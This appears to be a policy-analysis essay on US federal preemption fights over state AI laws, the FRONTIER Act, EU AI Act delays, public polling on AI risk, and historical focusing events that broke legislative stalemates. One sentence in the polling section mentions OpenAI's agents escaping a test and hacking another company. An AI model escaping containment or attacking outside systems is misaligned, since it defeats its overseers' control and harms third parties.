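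*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to its preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The White House might also have been an obstacle, because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

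Some of the criticism concerned timing. The draft relied on tests, risk measures and qualified auditors that did not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that preemption could take effect immediately while the federal replacements took years, leaving a period with no working rules. Developers would then gain the kind of delay that the Senate had refused them in 2025, even if nobody intended it.

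The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced the frontier part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They limited preemption to outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

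In other respects the new version was stricter on companies. Under the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. In return, nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on those grounds by any other route. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised earlier government action that relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

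The bill also follows part of Callander's advice. It would require a new under secretary of commerce to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. An auditor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Congress would therefore not need to predict which tests will matter in five years.

But the preemption clause had lost its three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for displacing state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *What They’re Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, reports that an auditing research institute that otherwise praised the bill wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The clause bars "new substantive obligations"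 on developers, so there could also be a dispute over whether duties already in state law count as new.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published the outline that would let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

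| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Ten years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Safety frameworks, audits of the largest developers, emergency orders |
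| Outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Not stated | As above, with wider incident reporting and duties on AI that builds AI |

Each proposal displaced fewer state laws and imposed greater federal duties than the one before it. Developers that wanted preemption could have had much better terms in mid-2025 if Blackburn and Cruz's five-year compromise had survived. They were offered less in 2026, partly because they needed Democratic votes and states had passed laws that a federal bill had to match.

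The latest text of the outline's bill is not public, and Congress has passed none of these proposals. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive AI law could pass within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one to be signed in that time. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some federal movement but questioned how far it would go.

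Lobbying does not explain all of the delay. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft covered so many subjects that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. In July the Science Committee cleared the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was with a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Even a popular bill with no organised opponents could have spent months in this process.

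### Europe moves its deadlines

In the European Union, companies openly asked for more time, and some got it. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. CCIA's European branch had called for a pause the week before. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

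Four months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to postpone part of the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, would take effect by December 2027 instead of August 2026, a delay of up to 16 months. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make these dates fixed.

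The Commission had a practical reason for the delay. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and companies could hardly prepare without them. Companies had also complained about the late standards, so it is hard to say how much their lobbying contributed to the delay and how much the technical problem did.

The postponement did little for frontier developers, because the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and the proposal left them in place. Employers, banks and manufacturers gained the most, but they gained only time, since the duties remained in law with later dates. The American moratorium, by contrast, would have suspended state rules for a decade without replacing them.

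### Whether differing state rules are costly

The industry's public argument for preemption is that companies cannot work efficiently under 50 sets of rules. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

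About $561 billion of that figure is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive without the state laws. Hardly any of the figure is the cost of complying with several laws at once. The total therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. If the effect on tax revenue were half as large, the estimate would fall to about $320 billion. If state safety laws made customers more willing to trust AI, the laws could offset some of the lost revenue by increasing adoption.

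The estimate also covers far more than frontier AI. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few of these laws regulate the development of the most capable models, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble each other. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours would usually meet the deadline in all three states, although California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would still have to follow three sets of definitions and deal with several state authorities, but companies with revenue above $500 million can handle that with legal staff and paperwork.

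Schruers has a stronger case on consumer products. Keith reports that Schruers pointed to laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it can collect to do so. A small company may find it cheaper to leave a state than to work out how to obey both requirements. Butler answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts with federal law. That would help with contradictory rules, though a company would have to wait for the court's decision.

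Better evidence would come from comparing how fast businesses adopted AI in states with and without a given law, before and after it took effect. Legislators have not found the existing evidence decisive. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill because it would add to the fragmentation, but he signed it.

### When waiting strengthens the other side

Callander's race rests on the assumption that time favours the industry. That has held so far for federal safety rules, since as of December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to do anything about catastrophic risk. On preemption, however, time has favoured the industry's opponents.

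The states are part of the reason. Fiefia told the December panel that states had acted because Congress had not. Once a state has a law, a federal bill that would override it gives the state's governor, attorney general and legislators a reason to organise. In Olson's terms, the moratorium created a small group with a large stake in opposing it, and forty attorneys general can coordinate much more easily than 250 million adults.

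Repeated attempts also give opponents time to raise money and use the industry's record against it. Leicht suspected that the $10 million campaign for preemption had prompted safety advocates to reveal their own super PAC before it was ready. Opponents can easily attack a legislator's vote to block state laws in an advertisement about a child harmed by a chatbot, even if the legislator meant only to stop duplicate paperwork. Such a case is more likely to appear the longer the fight lasts.

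Finally, a delayed bill has to compete with stricter ones. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, and other members have proposed compulsory shutdown switches and criminal penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of these proposals is close to passing, but they make the FRONTIER Act's audits look moderate.

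Safety groups do not always win when the industry loses. Leicht warned them that waiting would help stop preemption but was a poor way to get the rules they wanted. Their proposals are narrow and technical, while public anger about AI also concerns jobs, children and electricity bills. As more people join the opposition, legislators can offer them measures that are more popular than audits of a few companies.

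Developers can also still block a federal bill for some time. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Even if a strict bill got the other four votes, President Trump could veto it, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

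## What the public thinks about AI risk, and why opinion alone moves little

Most American voters in both parties want stricter AI rules than Congress has passed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development and only 8% wanted to speed it up. But AI usually ranks low when pollsters ask which issues matter most.

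### Regulation, pace and survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. It found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. The question tests support more than most do because it includes a drawback, though a vague slowdown is easier to accept than a higher bill or a lost job.

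People who are hopeful about AI often want more rules too. In one national survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% agreed.

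In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% thought the pace about right, 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC result had been almost the same in February, so most people held this view well before September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction and executives called for a slowdown.

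*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked for an overall view of AI in different ways. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Every survey found more negative views than positive ones, but the numbers depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. When Pew offered one to 3,488 adults in June 2026, 37% chose it, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% said good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

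Answers about human survival vary even more. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from this that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair only if "a risk" includes a tiny one, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

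Polls find less concern when they ask how likely or how serious the danger is. In the October Ipsos survey, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The spread between 27% and 73% is probably due more to differences in the questions than to people changing their minds, because Reuters/Ipsos got stable answers when it repeated a question. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025.

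### How AI ranks against other issues

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% listed AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not list AI among their top two issues.

Polls throughout 2026 gave similar results. The table adds figures from Blue Rose Research (2026), Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), which reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

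| Date in 2026 | Source | What the pollster asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 January | Blue Rose Research | The importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| 17–19 February | Napolitan News Service | The most important political issue, in the voter's own words | Not among the ten named answers |
| 29 May–3 June | Jain | The voter's top two issues | 6% |
| 9–13 July | Puck | The biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country | 2% biggest, 4% either |
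| 8–13 September | Infobae | The most important issue in deciding how to vote in November | Under 1%, including data centres |
| Published 8 October | Pew Research Center | Whether each of 16 issues was "very important" to the voter's choice | 44%, 11th |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions differ. The best evidence of movement comes from Blue Rose, which found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, though from a very low base. By September 20, 69% of adults said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the Siena poll, taken while researchers' warnings were in the headlines, found almost nobody who would vote mainly on AI.

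Pew's 44% looks much higher because people could call any number of issues "very important". A Quinnipiac question has the same weakness. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. A candidate can learn from that result which side to take if AI comes up, but not how many votes she would lose by ignoring it.

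### What people know, and how easily their answers move

In March 2026, only 14% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "a great deal" about AI, while 31% said a good amount, 34% "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". The answers had barely changed in a year.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. In December 2022, Pew described six everyday uses of AI, such as filtering spam, to 11,004 adults, and only 30% recognised all six as AI. ChatGPT was then a few weeks old, so people may do better now. But someone who recognises AI in a spam filter may not know what an audit rule requires.

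Pollsters have to work around people's uncertainty about AI. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that on some AI questions about a fifth of people say they are not sure, and that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". In Puck's July poll, 22% of voters did not know whether they approved of President Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% for his handling of the economy, immigration or foreign policy.

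Answers on AI policy depend heavily on the options a poll offers, so each side can cite a survey that suits it. When Quinnipiac gave people four choices in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. A Politico poll that month found 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, had reported just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause "until safety is proven".

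Mentioning cost can also have a large effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports another Politico poll, in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. These drops do not come from a randomised experiment, so some people may have been responding to the contrast between the questions.

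In randomised experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had some people read headlines about AI catastrophe and others read about AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. Campaigners can therefore add a new worry without displacing the old ones, though the effect may not last, since participants answered within minutes of reading the headlines.

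### Why legislators discount these answers

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. AI or data centres were included by 6%, and inflation by 93%. The staff judged voters' priorities correctly, since polls of voters gave similar results.

AI's low rank among public concerns cannot fully explain why opinion moves little. In Pew's list, gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%) were barely ahead of AI, and in Puck's poll even fewer people named either as the biggest issue. Yet few legislators think they can safely ignore guns or abortion, because established groups on both sides tell their supporters how each member voted. Safety groups are much newer and have no comparable mass membership, so a legislator who votes against an AI audit can expect that most people who favour audits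 will never hear about it.

Public concern about AI also consists of several concerns that polls often combine. In the October Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality. Extinction ranked lowest of these, at 33%. In the Politico poll, 29% worried most about electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. Each worry would need a different law. Compulsory audits of frontier models, for example, would not lower electricity bills. A legislator could respond to many of these voters by limiting data centres or paying for retraining, without regulating frontier developers.

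Voters don't agree on who should act, either. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). A month later, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China. Opponents of a particular bill can usually find a majority, or at least a large minority, that seems to agree with them.

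Neither party has had a clear electoral reason to take up the issue. In the Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. That may be changing, because 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. As an issue becomes more concentrated among one party's voters, that party gains more by campaigning on it, but a bill becomes less likely to win votes from the other party.

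European opinion is similar. In each of the six countries covered by the September Politico poll, including Britain, Germany, France and Spain, between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Greater public worry therefore doesn't obviously explain the European Union's stricter rules, although opinion may have been different when the EU adopted its AI Act, more than two years before the poll.

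### Should campaigners raise salience?

If legislators ignore public concern because it carries little weight, safety groups could try to make people care more. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that this will usually backfire when an issue needs exact rules.

His argument starts from how hard it is to see AI's effects. Its benefits are spread thinly through the economy, while a local round of layoffs makes the news. Some of the gravest risks, such as help with a biological attack, may give little warning before they cause harm. Once AI becomes a leading issue, people will therefore judge it by what already angers them, such as prices, big technology companies or harm to children, and politicians will fit it into their existing speeches. Support for a bill will then rise and fall with the economy or the day's news, regardless of whether the risk has changed.

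Reuters/Ipsos polling gives Leicht some support. The share of voters who feared for humankind hardly changed between August 2025 and October 2026, even though OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company during that time.

Leicht thinks this volatility is tolerable where a rough answer will do, or where nothing can pass without public anger behind it. His example is large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, and he advises preparing good proposals before the anger arrives. He considers frontier safety different because a badly designed rule can be worse than none. It might, for instance, lead developers to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He wants industry and safety groups to settle such rules early, and even to use their political money to keep candidates from making them a campaign issue for a while.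 He acknowledges the democratic objection to this, but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

The main practical objection, which Leicht also discusses, is that companies do not want regulation and will spend heavily to prevent it, so only public pressure can make them bargain. Culpepper's findings on quiet politics support this view. Leicht accepts that campaigners are rational to raise the issue's public salience if companies refuse every compromise. He warns companies that a few more months without rules could lead to much harsher ones later, and he notes that safety groups are now well funded. He therefore also relies on public pressure, but as a threat. The two sides disagree about whether developers will make concessions before anyone carries out that threat.

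Illinois is the best example for Leicht's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the state's audit bill, which became law in July 2026. That same month, Puck found that 2% of voters considered AI the country's biggest issue. The companies may have been anticipating future pressure, as Leicht would recommend, but they also had little to lose from an audit of their own commitments.

California's SB 53 is better evidence for Leicht's opponents. Its sponsor built on an expert report and bargained over the details away from public attention, much as Leicht would want. This produced a precise text, but it did not stop the bill from losing its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine.

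The defeat of the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws suggests that a broad, angry coalition is good at blocking proposals. Leicht agrees, noting that its members, from musicians in Nashville to listeners of Steve Bannon's programme, only had to dislike the same proposal. They have since struggled to agree on what they want instead. As an example of the result, he cites a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he calls so incoherent that would-be supporters defend it only for the message it sends. The proposal is evidence that attention produces imprecise bills, but it hasn't become law, so it doesn't show that attention produces imprecise rules.

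Attention to AI risk was unusually high in September 2026, yet the month ended with the voluntary White House agreement, which Trump could present as action without asking Congress for a law. This counts against the view that public pressure will force companies to act. However, Congress was away until after the elections, so a few weeks of attention had little chance of producing a statute.

The FRONTIER Act may offer a better test. Its sponsors wrote the detailed provisions in the summer, when few voters ranked AI highly, and Lori Trahan asked for stricter terms after the November elections. Leicht would expect the extra attention to make a deal harder to reach, and Trahan's Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the new terms by 1 December. If he or other Republicans do accept them, the campaigners will have a strong example of public pressure improving a carefully written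 bill.

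## How an event can break a legislative stalemate

Voters' fears about AI barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain why a bill stalls one year and passes the next. Wilson thought that entrepreneurial politics, where a rule benefits many people and burdens a few, often needed a dramatic event to succeed. Other political scientists have studied what such events change, how long the effect lasts, and why Congress legislates after some disasters but not others.

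### What a focusing event changes

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time.

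When everyone learns about a problem at the same time, the side that benefits from existing policy is weakened. Companies usually know about a problem in their industry before voters do, which helps them in what Culpepper called quiet politics. They lose this advantage when everybody sees the same oil-covered beach on the evening news. They also have to explain why the rules they defended didn't prevent the accident. Their critics have an easier job because journalists have already shown people the problem. Legislators who once ignored these critics now want to hear their proposals.

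In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen the issue or contain it. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups might blame how the whole industry ships oil, while oil companies might blame one captain. The effect also depends on who already works on the subject. Earthquakes had a standing community of engineers and seismologists who could recommend changes, while hurricanes had far fewer such advocates.

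### Why the bill has to come first

Attention alone doesn't produce a law. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. It describes three "streams" that run largely separately. In one, problems compete for officials' attention. In another, specialists draft and revise proposals. The third is politics, including elections, changes of leadership and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which officials care about a problem, have a workable proposal, and are willing and able to pass it.

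*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that specialists need to prepare proposals in advance because attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. A policy entrepreneur therefore keeps a proposal ready and waits for a problem it could plausibly solve. Most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much preparation can help. Suppose officials pay attention to a problem in one month out of ten, have an agreed proposal in half of all months, and have the votes in one month out of five. If the three are independent, they coincide in one month out of a hundred (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01). Keeping a proposal ready at all times doubles this to one month in fifty. The benefit may be greater, since Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when officials know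 a solution exists.

Specialists also change a proposal as they prepare it, revising it until it seems workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. This process, which Kingdon called "softening", often slims the proposal down, so a bill can become narrower even when no company has asked for a particular change.

Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, drawing on Kingdon, lists several reasons a policy window closes: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Companies can make the problem seem fixed sooner by announcing their own safety measures.

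### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem usually goes through five stages. At first, conditions are bad but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost them. In the fourth, they become discouraged, frightened or bored, often just as another problem is entering its own second stage. Finally, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest. Any agencies and programmes the government created during the alarm usually survive.

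Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. These problems hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting enough to hold people's interest. Inflation would fail the first test because nearly everyone notices it at the shops.

Downs based the cycle on his own observations, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in records of 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came either when public concern was greatest or just afterwards. In five areas they singled out, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

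This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects. But the federal government grew over these decades, so some of the increase after a peak in attention might have happened anyway. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that officials can reorganise an agency without changing its policy.

They also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If people discover it first, attention may fade with nothing enacted. If the law comes first, opponents face an agency whose staff and clients will defend it. An industry that expects it would lose a vote held today therefore has good reason to spend the next few months publicising the costs.

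### Long stability, then rapid change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy in a field often hardly changes for decades and then changes greatly within a few years, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet years, a small group of companies, officials and legislators controls policy in the field, helped by the field's favourable public image. In the 1950s, for example, many Americans associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity, and a single congressional committee handled nearly all nuclear legislation.

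Critics who keep losing in one place can try another, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. A success there brings the industry bad publicity, which attracts more critics and gives other officials a reason to claim some authority over the issue. This process can be slow for years and then speed up. An event has the most effect when the process has already begun.

Baumgartner and Jones also distinguished between two kinds of attention. Congress tends to create agencies to promote something when the public is enthusiastic about it, as it did for nuclear power after the Second World War, and to break up the existing arrangement when the public is critical. The amount of news coverage alone doesn't show which kind of attention an issue is getting.

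### How repetition makes a claim seem likelier

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how alarm about a danger can reinforce itself. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A dramatic event gives them an example that comes to mind easily, so the danger seems more likely. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the subject treat this as evidence. Others join in because they want approval or fear criticism. Each person who speaks up makes the danger more prominent, so it seems more likely to the next person.

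Learning from others in this way can be rational. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person has private evidence that is right two times out of three. The first two people say publicly what their evidence suggests. If both say "dangerous", a third person whose own evidence points to "safe" should still agree with them, because the evidence is two to one for danger. Everyone afterwards should also agree, whatever their own evidence suggests, so their agreement adds no information. If the chemical is safe, the first two people will both be wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them will share the mistake. If it is dangerous, they will both be right four times in nine.

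A cascade can therefore spread a true warning or a false one. Kuran and Sunstein note that companies as well as campaigners start cascades, for instance by publicising enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. They accept that such campaigns can overcome public indifference to real problems, but their main examples are costly mistakes, including the alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They wanted to insulate civil servants from sudden public demands and give people an accessible scientific database on risks. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* that people's views of risk also express their cultural values. If so, experts who set aside public fears may be overruling those values as well as correcting factual errors.

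The idea appeals to opponents of AI regulation. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls it the most important one he has come across in 20 years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies it to an Anthropic researcher's resignation that September, and points out that the warning's huge reach did not make it more credible than earlier ones. Its reach did not make it less credible either. A debate can also become more critical without opinions spreading from person to person. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) found that posts about ChatGPT became more critical after its launch mainly because more sceptical people had joined the discussion.

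### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on drug prices in December 1959. In April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962, administration officials and aides to other senators met the drug industry's lawyers without him and agreed on a much weaker text, which became the basis for the committee's bill.

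On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Its German manufacturer had withdrawn it in November 1961, so specialists already knew about the harm, but most American readers did not. Kefauver's staff had given the newspaper the story.

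The Kennedy administration then asked for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and the president signed the final law on 10 October, 12 weeks after the article. Drug companies could no longer easily oppose a safety law, but they still fought Kefauver's patent provisions, and the Senate refused to restore them.

The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. Kefauver had attached an existing solution to a new problem, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. Other provisions fitted the case better, such as the one that barred companies from launching a drug just because the FDA had failed to object in time.

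### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been considering bills on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. It had created a clean-up fund in 1986 but had not authorised anyone to spend from it. Much of the dispute was about preemption. Oil and shipping companies wanted federal limits on liability that would override stricter state laws, and wanted the United States to join international agreements that also limited liability. Senator George Mitchell of Maine, who had resisted both, had become majority leader two months before the spill.

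Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up. Oil companies announced they would jointly fund an organisation to respond to large spills, but kept lobbying for preemption and against compulsory double hulls. These efforts did not persuade Congress that the problem was solved, partly because tankers spilled more oil off Rhode Island, California and Texas, which renewed public attention before the final vote.

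In August 1990 the Senate approved the final bill by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 360 to 0. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, almost 17 months after the spill. The act raised the limits on liability and required double hulls on new tankers. It also let states impose stricter liability, although the companies had held out for years for a law that overrode the states. The companies did win some time, since some older tankers could remain in service until 2015.

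### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Many thousands of people left the area, and tens of thousands protested in Washington that May. The accident easily met Birkland's definition because it was sudden and rare and suggested that something much worse could happen.

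Congress had no bill like Kefauver's already pending. The Carter administration's main proposal on nuclear licensing, made the year before, would have sped up plant approvals. Critics wanted to stop construction, but in November 1979 the House rejected a six-month moratorium on new permits. A presidential commission recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member NRC but gave its chairman more power. In 1980 Congress added emergency-planning requirements and larger fines to a bill authorising the NRC's budget, but it passed no major new statute on reactor safety.

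Electricity companies quickly offered an alternative. By the end of 1979 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. They also stressed that the reactor's containment had held and that the accident had killed nobody. Critics thought the public had been lucky. Because the accident had no identified victims, each side could use it to support what it already believed.

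Regulation still became stricter. The NRC already had broad powers, so it could tighten its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans without a new law. Congress had made its main structural changes before the accident. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished its specialised nuclear committee. Baumgartner and Jones found that nuclear power's public image had turned negative well before the accident. A researcher who counted only statutes passed after 1979 would underestimate the effects of both the accident and the movement that preceded it.

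### The Equifax breach

Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, announced on 7 September 2017 that hackers had taken personal data on 143 million people, later revised to about 147 million. The stolen data included Social Security numbers. The company had failed to install a software fix that had been available since March.

Members of Congress had been introducing data-security bills since 2005, and the Obama administration had published a draft privacy bill in 2015. Lawmakers had never agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws or let consumers sue. Banks and retailers also disagreed about which security standards each should meet. On the day of the announcement, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a bill to limit damages in lawsuits against credit bureaus.

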